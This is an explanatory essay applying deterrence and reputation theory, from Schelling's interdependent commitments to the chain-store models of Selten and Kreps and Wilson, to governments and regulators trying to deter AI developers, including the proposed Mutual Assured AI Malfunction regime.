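# Reputation and Deterrence When Many AI Developers Are Watching

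## Threats, credibility and reputation in the deterrence of AI development

Deterrence is the use of threats to discourage someone from doing something. Modern deterrence theory developed around nuclear war, but tax authorities, police forces and competition regulators practise deterrence every day. In the past few years, writers on AI policy have asked whether governments could also deter developers from building dangerous AI systems by convincing them that anyone who exceeds a certain limit will be punished.

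Cold War theorists mostly considered two superpowers. AI development has many more participants, including rival states, large companies, and smaller groups that publish their models for anyone to download. Each of them can watch what happens to the first developer that breaks a rule. The deterrer is the party that makes the threat, and a challenger is anyone who might do what the deterrer forbids. A commitment is the deterrer's promise, stated or implied, to respond if someone does what it forbids.

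### Stopping an action before it starts

A deterrer can make the forbidden act likely to fail, which theorists call denial, or threaten a penalty even if it succeeds, which they call punishment. Most real strategies mix the two, according to *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how the United States can protect distant allies. Some theorists use the word deterrence only for military threats, while others include economic sanctions and diplomatic exclusion. The wider usage suits AI better, because most developers have more reason to fear a fine or the loss of their chip supply than an airstrike.

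The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from compellence, which makes them act. A deterrer says what the other side must not do and then waits, indefinitely if the threat works. A compeller usually has to start applying pressure and keep it up until the other side gives in, and has to set a deadline so that the other side can't stall. Schelling added that a demand to stop something already under way has some of the character of compellence, even though it sounds like a prohibition.

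Much of AI policy falls on the boundary between deterring and compelling. A government is deterring a company when it tells it not to begin a training run. Telling the company to abandon a run on which it has already spent heavily is closer to compelling it, and the government should expect more resistance. Neither kind of threat can undo the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it, because nobody can recall the copies. A threat against open release therefore has to work before the weights are published.

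Timing also separates general from immediate deterrence. General deterrence is the ongoing effort to discourage challenges that nobody is yet seriously planning, such as a published rule against training very large models without a licence. Immediate deterrence tries to stop a particular challenger who is about to act, as when a minister telephones a company that has already rented the computers. *What Deters and Why* treats immediate deterrence as harder, because the challenger has urgent reasons to go ahead and loses something by turning back once preparations have begun.

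A deterrer's past conduct plausibly matters most for general deterrence, because a company deciding whether to even plan a forbidden project has little to go on except how the government treated others. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* reports that countries that act irresolutely are more likely to face new challenges, an effect that extends well beyond the standoff in which they gave way.

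Deterrence also requires an assurance that whoever complies with a threat will not be punished anyway. Schelling wrote that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the person who stops can expect not to be shot. Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign-policy think tank, lists assurance among the requirements of deterrence, alongside capability and will. If a laboratory expects to be sabotaged whatever it does, it has no reason to hold back and some reason to develop AI faster.

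### Capability, resolve and bluff

Credibility is the probability a challenger assigns to the deterrer carrying out its threat, so two challengers can assign different probabilities to the same threat. Capability is the means to carry out the threat, and a deterrer can have plenty of it and still lack credibility. Schelling observed that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that the same troops would defend France. He also borrowed a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives but is left alone by the London police. The chemist always carries a bomb, with one hand on the trigger. He tells a companion that he is safe because the police believe he would set it off, and that the bomb alone would not protect him.

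The police believe in the chemist's resolve, his willingness to suffer the harm that carrying out his threat would do him. *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes (Slantchev 2014), gives a reason to doubt resolve. The maker of a threat has to carry it out only if it fails, and by then the challenger has already done what the threat was meant to prevent. A government that fines its own leading AI company, cuts a chip exporter off from its best customer or bombs a foreign data centre also hurts itself. Once its threat has failed, it may well prefer to let the matter drop, and challengers can work this out in advance.

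A bluff is a threat that the deterrer would not carry out if someone tested it. But as Schelling noted, governments have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act. Outsiders see only the retreat, so they find it hard to tell whether the threat was a bluff.

A deterrer can make its threats more credible by giving up the choice of whether to carry them out. Slantchev's main example is the stationing of American troops in Western Europe during the Cold War. They could not have won a land war against the Red Army, but a Soviet invasion would have had to kill thousands of them, and the United States would then have found it very hard to stay out of the war. On a smaller scale, many countries have procedures that automatically impose tariffs on subsidised imports. An AI regulator could similarly set penalties that apply without a fresh political decision.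 Where the deterrer keeps its discretion, challengers have to judge its resolve from other evidence, most obviously how it responded last time.

### Reputation as a belief about conduct

*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines a reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or tendencies that is based on the actor's past behaviour. A reputation for resolve is the belief that the actor is unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes. The paper recommends asking what a reputation is for and who holds the belief, since one state can have several reputations at once. A regulator might have a reputation for toughness among large companies and a reputation for never noticing small ones. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, argues that scholars have concentrated on resolve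 and neglected other kinds of reputation. For a regulator, a reputation for detecting violations, or for leaving compliant firms alone, could matter as much as one for resolve.

Dafoe and colleagues model the way such beliefs change with Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a deterrer is one of two types. The tough type always punishes a challenger who crosses the line, and the weak type punishes half the time. An observer who cannot tell them apart gives each a probability of 0.5. Now picture 100 such deterrers. Fifty are tough, and all fifty punish. Fifty are weak, and twenty-five of those punish. An observer who sees a punishment is therefore looking at one of seventy-five cases, and in fifty of them the deterrer is tough. The belief that the deterrer is tough rises from one half to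 two thirds:

P(tough | punishment) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

An observer who sees a retreat can rule out the tough type altogether, because a tough deterrer never retreats. The belief falls to zero.

A second punishment would raise the observer's belief that the deterrer is tough to four fifths, and a third would raise it to eight ninths. No number of punishments would make the observer certain, but a single retreat at any point would reduce the belief to zero. Credibility changes less than reputation because even a weak deterrer sometimes punishes. The observer initially expects punishment with probability 0.75, since the tough type always punishes and the weak type does so half the time. This probability rises to about 0.83 after one punishment and falls to 0.5 after a retreat.

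Those shifts can be enough to change what a developer does. Suppose a company would earn $60 million by crossing the line and lose $100 million if punished. While it puts the chance of punishment at 0.75, its expected loss is $75 million, so it doesn't cross. If it then sees the government back down against another developer and lowers its estimate to 0.5, its expected loss falls to $50 million. Crossing becomes profitable, even though the government has said nothing to this company and done nothing to it.

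The result depends on what the observer assumes. If tough deterrers also let a violation pass one time in ten, perhaps because they are busy elsewhere, a retreat lowers the observer's belief that a deterrer is tough from one half to one sixth instead of zero. If both types would have let this violation pass, the observer learns nothing from the retreat. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku islands, which both Japan and China claim. If nobody thinks the American commitment to Japan covers the islands, failing to defend Japan's claim would do little harm to America's reputation. If others think it does, the harm could be real. The harm from a retreat therefore depends partly on whether observers thought there was a line, and in AI, where few lines have a long history, they may well disagree.

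Reputation can also make a deterrer's threat more credible. A deterrer will punish a challenger at a loss today if backing down would damage its reputation and if protecting that reputation will gain it more in later disputes than it loses now. Challengers who understand this have reason to believe the threat. Dafoe and colleagues describe the mechanism as using future payoffs as collateral for a present commitment. The collateral is worth most to a deterrer who expects many more challenges, as a government facing a whole industry does.

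### Who might deter whom in AI

The best-known proposal for deterrence between states is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* and named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They assume that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival that kept control of such a system could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control would endanger everyone. Any state that makes a bid for AI dominance should therefore expect others to sabotage the project before it finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that begins with spying on the developer, followed by covert interference that spoils training runs or makes chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres and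 power plants, then physical strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities and threats to assets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since sabotage is fairly easy and hardening a giant data centre is slow and expensive. It suggests that governments could make the standoff more stable by making the ladder known in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

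Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later named fully autonomous AI research as an activity worth deterring, and described the sabotage as pre-emption, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. The threat is then credible mainly because the rival's project is dangerous, and less because of the saboteur's record. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the deterrent works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. That may be so for the state under threat, but reputations depend on conduct that others can observe, and other developers learn little about any government's resolve from a training run that fails mysteriously. Critics such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites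 opposing views of the proposal.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage deters powerful states but cannot be relied on against terrorist groups and small pariah states, which are less predictable. The great powers must therefore deny these groups and states the means to do harm with AI. They would do this by tracking advanced AI chips and stopping them from being smuggled, guarding the weights of the most capable models against theft, and building safeguards into AI services so that malicious users can't get anything dangerous from them.

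Most AI developers are neither great powers nor terrorists. Companies weigh costs against benefits, and so do many of the groups that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers also face different deterrers. An export-control agency practises denial when it decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, but it also relies on threatening manufacturers, resellers and smugglers with penalties for evading the rules. A regulator can threaten a company with fines or an order to withdraw a product, but it has less power over an open-weight developer, especially one working abroad. A coalition of states could also make threats. According to MIRI's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be ready to destroy an offending data centre by airstrike.

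One government may threaten to sabotage a rival state's AI project while also policing chip exports and regulating companies at home. Its challengers have different goals and fears, but they can all learn from the news how it treats the others. Schelling held that a country's commitments depend on one another, so giving way on one weakens the rest. If that holds for AI, a government that overlooks one violation to avoid a conflict may lose credibility with every other developer; otherwise, it can judge each case separately. Before deciding whether to punish a developer, the government needs to know how much credibility it would lose with the others by letting the violation pass.

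## Schelling's argument that commitments depend on one another

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argued that the United States had committed itself to defending so many distant places mainly because its "threats are interdependent". If it failed to react in one place, the Soviets would not believe it would react in the next. Even if the place under attack had little value of its own, defending it preserved the Soviet leaders' belief that the United States would react elsewhere.

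### California, Berlin and Quemoy

Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union take California, which everyone had expected the Americans to defend. The Americans could not then persuade the Soviets that they would defend Oregon, Florida or Maine. He joked that if the Americans then fought for Texas, the Soviets could sue for breach of promise, because the Americans had practically told them they could have it.

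A retreat can make a deterrer look weak, but it can also lead a challenger to sincerely believe that the deterrer no longer forbids the act. If a government ignores one unlicensed training run and punishes the next, the second developer may have thought the licensing rule no longer applied.

Berlin shows how much depends on the wording of a commitment. Western troops, including about 7,000 Americans, occupied West Berlin, a small area with exact borders. They could not yield gracefully, and Schelling ranked the city among the most secure outposts of modern times. The Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could decide that their obligations did not require them to knock it down, and Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this lenient reading. Vague limits also let challengers advance in steps too small to provoke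 a response, which he called salami tactics.

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland, after they fled to Formosa (now usually called Taiwan). As Schelling told it, the United States never set out to defend Quemoy and might have preferred the Communists to take it in 1949. By 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was saying that the country could not accept leaving the island under duress. Chiang had enlarged this unwanted American commitment and made leaving harder by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, where they could hardly have escaped under fire.

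A government can have a commitment that it has never declared. The United States had little or no formal obligation to India, yet when China attacked in the autumn of 1962, it was almost as committed as if it had signed a treaty. Schelling concluded that a commitment is "not so much a policy as a prediction". Officials cannot decide in advance what they will do in every contingency, so observers have to forecast their behaviour from their motives and constraints. This helps explain why commitments might depend on one another. If the same officials, with the same motives, will decide what to do about Berlin and about Quemoy, their conduct in one place is evidence of what they will do in the other. Similarly, a developer trying to predict whether a regulator will enforce a rule will consider the people who enforce it and the pressures on them, as well as the text of the rule.

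### One audience or many

Schelling had a small audience in mind. He wrote that the United States' most important reputation was the one it had with Soviet and Chinese leaders. He thought it would be bad if Europeans, Latin Americans or other Asians considered Americans cowardly, but far worse if the Soviets did. He read even the Formosa resolution of 1955, in which Congress backed the defence of Chiang Kai-shek's Taiwan, as more a message to the Soviet bloc than a reassurance to Chiang.

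Later critics often attributed to him the broader claim that a state's past behaviour decides its credibility with everyone. *Selling Schelling Short* (2015), a defence of his work, argues that they mistook remarks about the Soviet-American rivalry for a general law. It draws on his earlier book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which separates "continuous negotiations", where the same two parties keep meeting, from "intersecting negotiations", where one party bargains with several others. Schelling's books give examples of three different relationships between a deterrer and its observers.

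In the Cold War, the United States faced one main challenger across many issues. If it had given way in Berlin, the Soviet leaders who saw this would also have decided whether to test it elsewhere, so they would have had good reason to remember. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is close to this case because, as MIRI points out, it is aimed at the United States and China. If either country let the other's AI project cross a declared line, the same rival government would later be judging whether to believe that country's next threat.

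*Selling Schelling Short* quotes Schelling's example of a union that negotiates with many plants, while the management of each plant deals with no other union. The union can say convincingly that it can't make a concession at one plant because it would have to make the same one at all the others, but the management can't make that argument. Most AI deterrence is similar, with one regulator or export-control agency facing a whole industry. The agency can tell a company that if it let that company off, it would have to let every company off. For the tactic to work, the company only has to believe that the agency cares about its record, whether or not other companies would actually learn anything from a concession.

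Allies want to know whether the deterrer will protect them. In a footnote, Schelling retold a story from Rome's wars with Carthage. Rome had declined to defend the allied Spanish town of Saguntum, and Hannibal destroyed it. When the Romans then asked another Spanish people, the Volciani, to join them, an elder told them to seek allies where nobody had heard of Saguntum. A country that gives up an AI project because a coalition has promised to restrain its rivals is in the same position as the Volciani. So is a company that obeys an expensive safety rule and watches to see what happens to a competitor that breaks it.

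Schelling's argument is most persuasive for a single rival, which has an obvious reason to use what it learns about the deterrer in planning its next move. When a regulator backs down before a large domestic company, a small developer abroad may see no connection to its own case. But two developers who break the same licensing rule may have more in common than Berlin and Quemoy did. *Selling Schelling Short* argues that lessons carry over best between closely similar cases. In 2013, a year after President Obama called the use of chemical weapons a red line, Syrian government forces killed some 1,400 people with sarin, and several American politicians said that failing to respond would embolden adversaries everywhere. The article argues that American conduct could plausibly have affected later dealings with the Syrian government, and perhaps with Iran over its nuclear programme, but that Syria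 and Ukraine were too different for a lesson to carry over.

### The argument in five premises

Schelling did not set his argument out in steps. For a retreat before one challenger to be a mistake because of its effect on others, five things have to be true:

1. Other potential challengers see the retreat.
2. They read it as a lack of resolve.
3. They apply that reading to their own case.
4. Some of them challenge the deterrer who otherwise would not have.
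5. The resulting loss is greater than the cost of standing firm now.

A weak link anywhere reduces the expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator lets a violation pass while 50 other developers are in the market. Each has an 80% chance of hearing about it. A developer who hears has a 50% chance of taking it as weakness, and one who does so has a 50% chance of thinking that the regulator would be equally weak towards it. A developer who gets that far has a 10% chance of committing a violation it would otherwise have avoided. The regulator should then expect one extra violation:

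50 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1

If each violation does $100 million of harm, and punishing the original offender would have cost $40 million more than it achieved in that case alone, the regulator should have punished. But if the chance of hearing and the chance of applying the lesson are both halved, the expected harm drops to $25 million and the regulator should not punish.

Developers may not hear of a retreat if the regulator settles in private. Those who do may attribute it to a vague rule or a staff shortage. A developer who generally doubts the regulator's resolve may still believe a particular threat because so much is at stake. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, makes a similar point about international agreements. Leaders might hesitate to use military force to enforce one, but leaders frightened enough to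 restrain their own country's AI development would probably be frightened enough to act against violators too. If developers reason that way, they would learn little from an earlier retreat over something minor.

Schelling treated the last premise as a matter of judgement. In his best-known statement of it, in the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*, he wrote that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in Korea to save face, and that it was "undoubtedly worth it". As *Selling Schelling Short* shows, he had called the ordinary kind of face "a frivolous asset to preserve". The kind he thought worth fighting for consisted of other people's expectations about how a country would act, and he added that even this was not always worth the sacrifice and risk. Critics have nonetheless quoted his remark about Korea as proof that he would fight for prestige however great the losses.

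Schelling gave little evidence for the steps in between. His example of losing California is imaginary. He said that Western inaction over the Berlin Wall "cost us something", but the only harm he described was disappointment on the Western side, and he did not identify any Soviet challenge that resulted. His examples make the argument plausible but don't show how often a retreat leads to new challenges.

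### Making a commitment and getting out of one

Schelling thought a nation should limit its commitments, even though each might gain support from the rest. If Congress passed something like the Formosa resolution for every small place it wanted the Soviets to leave alone, it would "cheapen the currency", because a nation can be exceptionally concerned about only so many things. An AI regulator that declares a red line for every worrying capability runs the same risk. Developers will doubt that it can care intensely about all of them, and each line it fails to defend gives them a reason to doubt the others.

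A deterrer does not fully control which commitments it has. Schelling complained that Western governments had spent a decade treating China as if it were a Soviet California, which the Soviets would have to defend as they would their own soil. This expectation helped make it true, because the Soviets would have lost more by abandoning an ally that everyone assumed they must protect. Something similar could happen in AI without any government intending it. If companies, journalists and foreign officials all assume that a regulator must act when someone publishes a certain kind of model, the regulator will damage its reputation by doing nothing, even if it never promised to act.

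Governments that want to get out of a commitment usually start by redescribing it. After the Berlin Wall went up, American diplomats argued that it had not violated any essential American rights. Schelling found this only partly persuasive, because people had expected some response. He thought the embarrassment would have been smaller if the government had foreseen the Wall and prepared public opinion for it. The Soviets faced the same problem over Cuba in 1962. In September they warned that an attack on the island would start a war. In October, after President Kennedy demanded that they remove their missiles, they accused the United States of piracy and wrote as if the dispute concerned only the Caribbean. Schelling read this as an attempt to dismantle a commitment they had never completed.

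A commitment is useful only if it is hard to escape, so words alone are not enough. If Dulles could have freed the United States from Quemoy by announcing that the island was not worth a fight, nobody would have had much reason to believe his promise to defend it. Observers would also have learned from the announcement that they could not rely on similar promises elsewhere. A rival can also make a commitment harder to escape. Schelling noted that from 1958 the Chinese kept up enough military pressure on Quemoy that any American withdrawal would have looked like flight. A regulator that does not intend to enforce a rule should therefore narrow or repeal it while nobody is breaking it, because the same change will look like surrender once a developer has openly defied the rule.

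### Womack's objection

Schelling wrote in his preface that he expected his analysis to hold in a world of several competing powers as well as in one divided between two. The political scientist Brantly Womack disagrees in *Contra Schelling* (2025). He argues that *Arms and Influence* assumes that states mainly bargain as adversaries, that security matters more than trade and every other concern, and that the United States can dominate its own sphere of influence. All three assumptions were easier to accept in the 1960s. Today even small states have many partners, and a state under threat can resist or turn to other partners. Womack argues that coercion works only when the target lacks alternatives. American tariffs have limited force against China, for instance, because China sells more than twice as much to the rest of Pacific Asia as it does to the United States.

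Womack also thinks coercion drives away the countries that witness it. When the United States imposes sanctions, other countries see what could happen to them and reduce their dependence on American markets and banks. Womack therefore separates command credibility, the ability to make others comply, from leadership credibility, which a power earns by reassuring others that it will respect their autonomy. In this account, Vladimir Putin tried to restore Russia's command over Ukraine by invading it in 2022, and in doing so destroyed any chance of leading Russia's other neighbours.

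The objection clearly has merit for AI. A developer who can rent computers in another country, or build on a model someone else has published, has less to fear from any one government. *The Closing Window* likewise predicts that international coordination will become harder if AI development spreads to more countries, because there would be more parties to satisfy.

A defender of Schelling can reply that Womack's onlookers behave much as Schelling said they would, since they watch how the United States treats someone else and apply the lesson to themselves. But they draw a different lesson, that the United States is dangerous to depend on. Commitments are still interdependent on this view, but standing firm has a further drawback, because each punishment may lead other developers to look for suppliers and customers beyond the deterrer's reach.

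How much a threat can hurt a developer depends on what the deterrer can withhold. Small Wars Journal (2026), in a summary of arguments about economic coercion, lists advanced chips, dollar clearing and rare earths as goods that a supplier can nearly monopolize and that have few substitutes. A threat to cut off a developer's chips can therefore still hurt, even when there are many developers. The summary also warns that overusing such leverage encourages others to build parallel systems. The threat is also weaker against a developer who already has all the chips it needs.

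Womack grants that the United States still holds a central position in the world's financial and data systems, and that Schelling's advice to tie threats to the opponent's behaviour remains sound. Womack would make sanctions proportionate to the offence and lift them when the offender complies, which fits Schelling's insistence on assurance. If a government cuts off a developer's chips for a stated violation and restores them once the violation ends, other developers have less reason to look for another supplier than if there were no way to get the restrictions lifted.

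## The chain-store model of a defender facing one entrant after another

Schelling made his case with examples from history and a few imaginary ones. Economists later turned the same idea into mathematics while arguing about price wars. They wanted to know whether a dominant firm would sell at a loss to punish a new competitor and scare off others. In their models, a defender (the deterrer) faces a series of entrants (the challengers) who arrive one at a time. These models let us calculate when a deterrer gains by punishing one challenger purely to deter the rest.

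### Selten's twenty towns

The game theorist Reinhard Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, which became a journal article in 1978, imagined a chain store and its potential competitors. The store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, and each knows what happened in all the earlier towns. If a competitor opens, the chain store can share the market peacefully or start a price war. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, uses these profits for a single town:

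| What happens in the town | Chain store earns | Competitor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor opens, chain store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor opens, chain store fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain store does best if nobody enters, but once someone has entered, it earns more by sharing the market than by fighting. A government often faces the same choice once a company has broken a rule.

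Game theorists work out what rational players would do by reasoning backwards from the last town, a method called backward induction. In town 20 the chain store has no later competitors to deter, so if the competitor opens, the chain store will share the market and earn 2 rather than fight and earn 0. The competitor can work this out, so it opens and earns 2 instead of the 1 it would earn by staying out. A price war in town 19 wouldn't deter the competitor in town 20, which will open whatever happens, so the chain store shares the market in town 19 too. The same argument applies to town 18 and then to every earlier town. All 20 competitors open, the chain store fights none of them, and it earns 40 in total, compared with the 100 it would have earned if everyone had stayed out.

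Suppose instead that the chain store plans to fight every entrant, so every competitor stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium because no player could gain by changing only its own plan. Game theorists discard it because it depends on a bluff, since the chain store would not fight if the competitor in the last town entered.

Selten accepted the logic of the induction but did not expect well-informed people to behave that way. Trockel illustrates why with an example in which the chain store has fought the first seven competitors. By backward induction, the eighth should still open, since a rational chain store will share, but a sensible person might instead expect another price war after seeing seven. If the eighth competitor and the eight after it all stay out, the chain store earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those nine towns, which is already more than the 40 it would have earned by sharing in all 20.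 Selten called this disagreement between game theory and plausible behaviour a paradox, and thought that explaining it would require a theory of people's limited rationality.

If real challengers reasoned by backward induction, no deterrer could build a reputation for resolve when everyone knew which challenge would be the last. One way to avoid this result is to assume that nobody knows. Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* explains that backward induction has no starting point without a last period. A constant chance that the game will end after each round has the same effect, but a fixed final date, however distant, brings the paradox back. However, almost any outcome is possible in an endless game. The defender may fight anyone who enters and so deter everyone, or it may fight nobody and face entry in every town, and the theory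 gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### A small doubt about the defender

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the last town but dropped Selten's assumption that competitors know exactly what a price war costs the chain store. Real competitors do not know this, and may suspect that the owner has unusually low costs or enjoys a fight. In the model, entrants believe the defender is tough with probability p. A tough defender gains by fighting even in a single encounter, so it always fights. A weak defender, like Selten's chain store, would rather give way if it faced only one entrant.

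They also simplified the payoffs. An entrant gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the defender gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the defender fights, where b is between 0 and 1. A weak defender gets 0 if it gives way, −1 if it fights, and a if the entrant stays out, where a is greater than 1.

The number b is the entrant's gain as a fraction of the punishment. For instance, a company that stands to gain $60 million or lose $100 million has a b of 0.6.

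Kreps and Wilson showed that when n entrants are left, the next one stays out if p is greater than b to the power n. The reasoning again starts from the end. With one entrant left, only a tough defender would fight, so the entrant can expect b − p on average and stays out if p is greater than b. With two left, a weak defender has a reason to fight, because a fight might scare off the last entrant. It will do so only if it raises that entrant's belief in a tough defender from p to at least b. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p divided by the probability that the defender, tough or weak, would have fought. The belief therefore reaches b when this overall probability is p/b. The entrant stays out if p/b is greater than b, which is the same as p being greater than b². Each extra entrant adds another factor of b:

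Overall probability of a fight with n entrants left = p / b^(n−1), or 1 if that is smaller

The next entrant stays out if p / b^(n−1) > b, that is, if p > b^n

Because b is less than 1, b^n becomes very small when many entrants remain, and a slight suspicion of toughness is then enough to deter. With 20 entrants the results are as follows:

| Probability that the defender is tough (p) | Entrant's gain (b) | Entrants who stay out before anyone enters |
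|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the top row, the fourth-to-last entrant stays out because 0.1 is more than 0.5⁴, which is 0.0625. The next one enters because 0.1 is less than 0.5³, which is 0.125. With 100 entrants instead of 20, the first 97 would stay out. If entrants were ten times less suspicious, only three more would enter.

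There are no fights during those first 17 encounters. The defender may well be weak, but entrants stay out because they know it would fight any early entrant to protect its reputation. A regulator that has never punished anyone may therefore have a very effective threat, and observers could not tell from its record alone whether it was tough.

Reputation gives little protection against entrants with much to gain. When b is 0.9, b²⁰ is about 0.12, which is more than 0.1, so the first entrant enters. It expects a fight with probability 0.74, but only a probability above 0.9 would keep it out. A weak defender's expected earnings over the whole game are zero, the same as if it had no reputation.

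A deterrer in this position may do better by lowering b than by working on its reputation. If a company gains $90 million by breaking a rule and the penalty is $100 million, b is 0.9. Raising the penalty to $180 million lowers b to 0.5. With 20 such companies, this increases the number that stay out before the first one enters from 0 to 17, provided the heavier penalty is no harder for the regulator to impose.

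### What the weak defender does near the end

When p is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the third-from-last entrant comes in. A weak defender then mixes, which means that it fights with a certain probability and otherwise gives way. Kreps and Wilson's formula for that probability is:

(1 − b^(n−1)) × p / ((1 − p) × b^(n−1)) = (0.75 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.25) = 1/3

Neither always giving way nor always fighting makes sense for a weak defender at this point. If a weak defender always gave way, entrants would take a fight as proof that the defender was tough, and the last two would stay out. A weak defender would then do better to fight. But if it always fought, entrants would learn nothing from a fight and would still put the chance of a tough defender at 0.1. The next one would enter, and the weak defender would have gained nothing by fighting.

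With the mixture, the entrant faces a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so it gains 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average by entering. If the defender gives way, everyone learns that it is weak and the last two entrants also come in. If it fights, their belief that it is tough rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The next entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/a. The weak defender loses 1 by fighting and gains a payoff of a with probability 1/a, which is worth 1 on average. It is willing to randomize because it does equally well by fighting or giving way.

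### Other sources of doubt

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently reached the same conclusion in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. They traced Selten's paradox to common knowledge that the chain store would rather share, meaning that every player knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. In their model, the defender always loses money by fighting, but entrants think there is a small chance that the defender follows a fixed rule, such as fighting everyone. Any such chance, however small, is enough for deterrence to work.

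Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that deterrence can work even when every entrant knows the defender is weak, as long as none of them is sure that the others know. A laboratory with good contacts in government may have heard that the regulator hates enforcing a rule. It still has reason to comply if it thinks the regulator would punish it to look tough to laboratories that have not heard this.

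Milgrom and Roberts also found two limits on deterrence. Some markets are so lucrative that an entrant will go in even if it is certain of a fight. A reputation is also worth less to a defender that expects to use it rarely or cares little about the future. Kreps and Wilson calculated that a weak defender gives way to the first entrant if it values next period's profit at less than 1/(a + 1) of this period's, which is one third when a is 2. A minister who expects to leave office before the next violation may value the future even less than that, although the government as a whole would gain from standing firm.

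Kreps and Wilson found that their result is the same if a single rival, rather than a series of different entrants, gets 20 chances to enter, as long as the defender knows what the rival has to gain. If the defender doesn't know, the rival can build a reputation too. It may be strong, meaning it would enter even if it were certain of a fight, or it may be weak and pretending to be strong. The two sides then play a game of chicken, in which each keeps taking losses from fights in the hope that the other will give in first. Two great powers threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects are closer to this than to a chain store facing small shops.

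### Patience and imperfect evidence

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result. A long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once but have seen all earlier play. The opponents assign some positive probability to the player being committed to the action it would most like others to expect. In any Nash equilibrium, the player's payoff has a lower bound, which approaches what it would earn if everyone were sure of the commitment as the player becomes more patient. This narrows the range of possible outcomes in endless games by ruling out equilibria in which a very patient defender does badly.

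Lecture slides by Manea (2016), *Reputation*, sketch the proof, which rests on the fact that opponents can underestimate a player who always takes the committed action only a limited number of times. In the chain-store game with p = 0.1 and b = 0.5, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. If the defender does fight, the belief that it is tough must at least double, from 0.1 to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. After three fights nobody else enters. If a is 2 and the defender values each period at 99% of the one before, the worst it can get by always fighting is an average of about 1.91 per period:

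0.99³ × 2 − (1 − 0.99³) × 1 ≈ 1.91

If the defender values each period at only half the one before, its guaranteed average payoff is −0.63, so the guarantee is worthless. With b at 0.9, it could take 21 fights to convince everyone, and even the patient defender's guarantee drops to about 1.43. A government could find it worthwhile to fight that long against very tempted developers, but only if it expected to keep facing them for many years.

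The basic theorem covers games in which both sides move at once. It needs adjusting when the opponent moves first, because observers can't always tell the defender's possible strategies apart. For instance, if a competitor stays out, nobody sees how the chain store would have treated it. This matters little in the chain-store game, because the defender wants competitors to stay out.

Reputation can also work when opponents have short memories. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) studies a class of games in which each opponent sees only how often a patient player took each action in that player's last few encounters. The patient player can still get approximately the payoff it would get from commitment, even when opponents see only the most recent encounter.

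Reputations are more fragile when opponents see each action imperfectly. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003; final version 2004) showed that a player in this situation cannot forever keep a reputation for doing something it would not do in a single encounter, such as a weak defender's reputation for fighting. Once opponents are nearly sure that the player is committed, one bad signal barely changes their minds, so the player loses almost nothing by slacking a little. But the temptation keeps recurring, and over many encounters opponents notice the slacking.

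Suppose developers are 99% sure that a regulator is tough. A tough regulator's cases end without a visible penalty 10% of the time, and a weak regulator's 50% of the time. One case without a visible penalty lowers the developers' belief from 99% to about 95%. If they could see everything the regulator did and knew that a tough one never drops a case, a single dropped case would lower their belief to zero. The regulator would then have a strong reason never to drop one, and could keep its reputation indefinitely.

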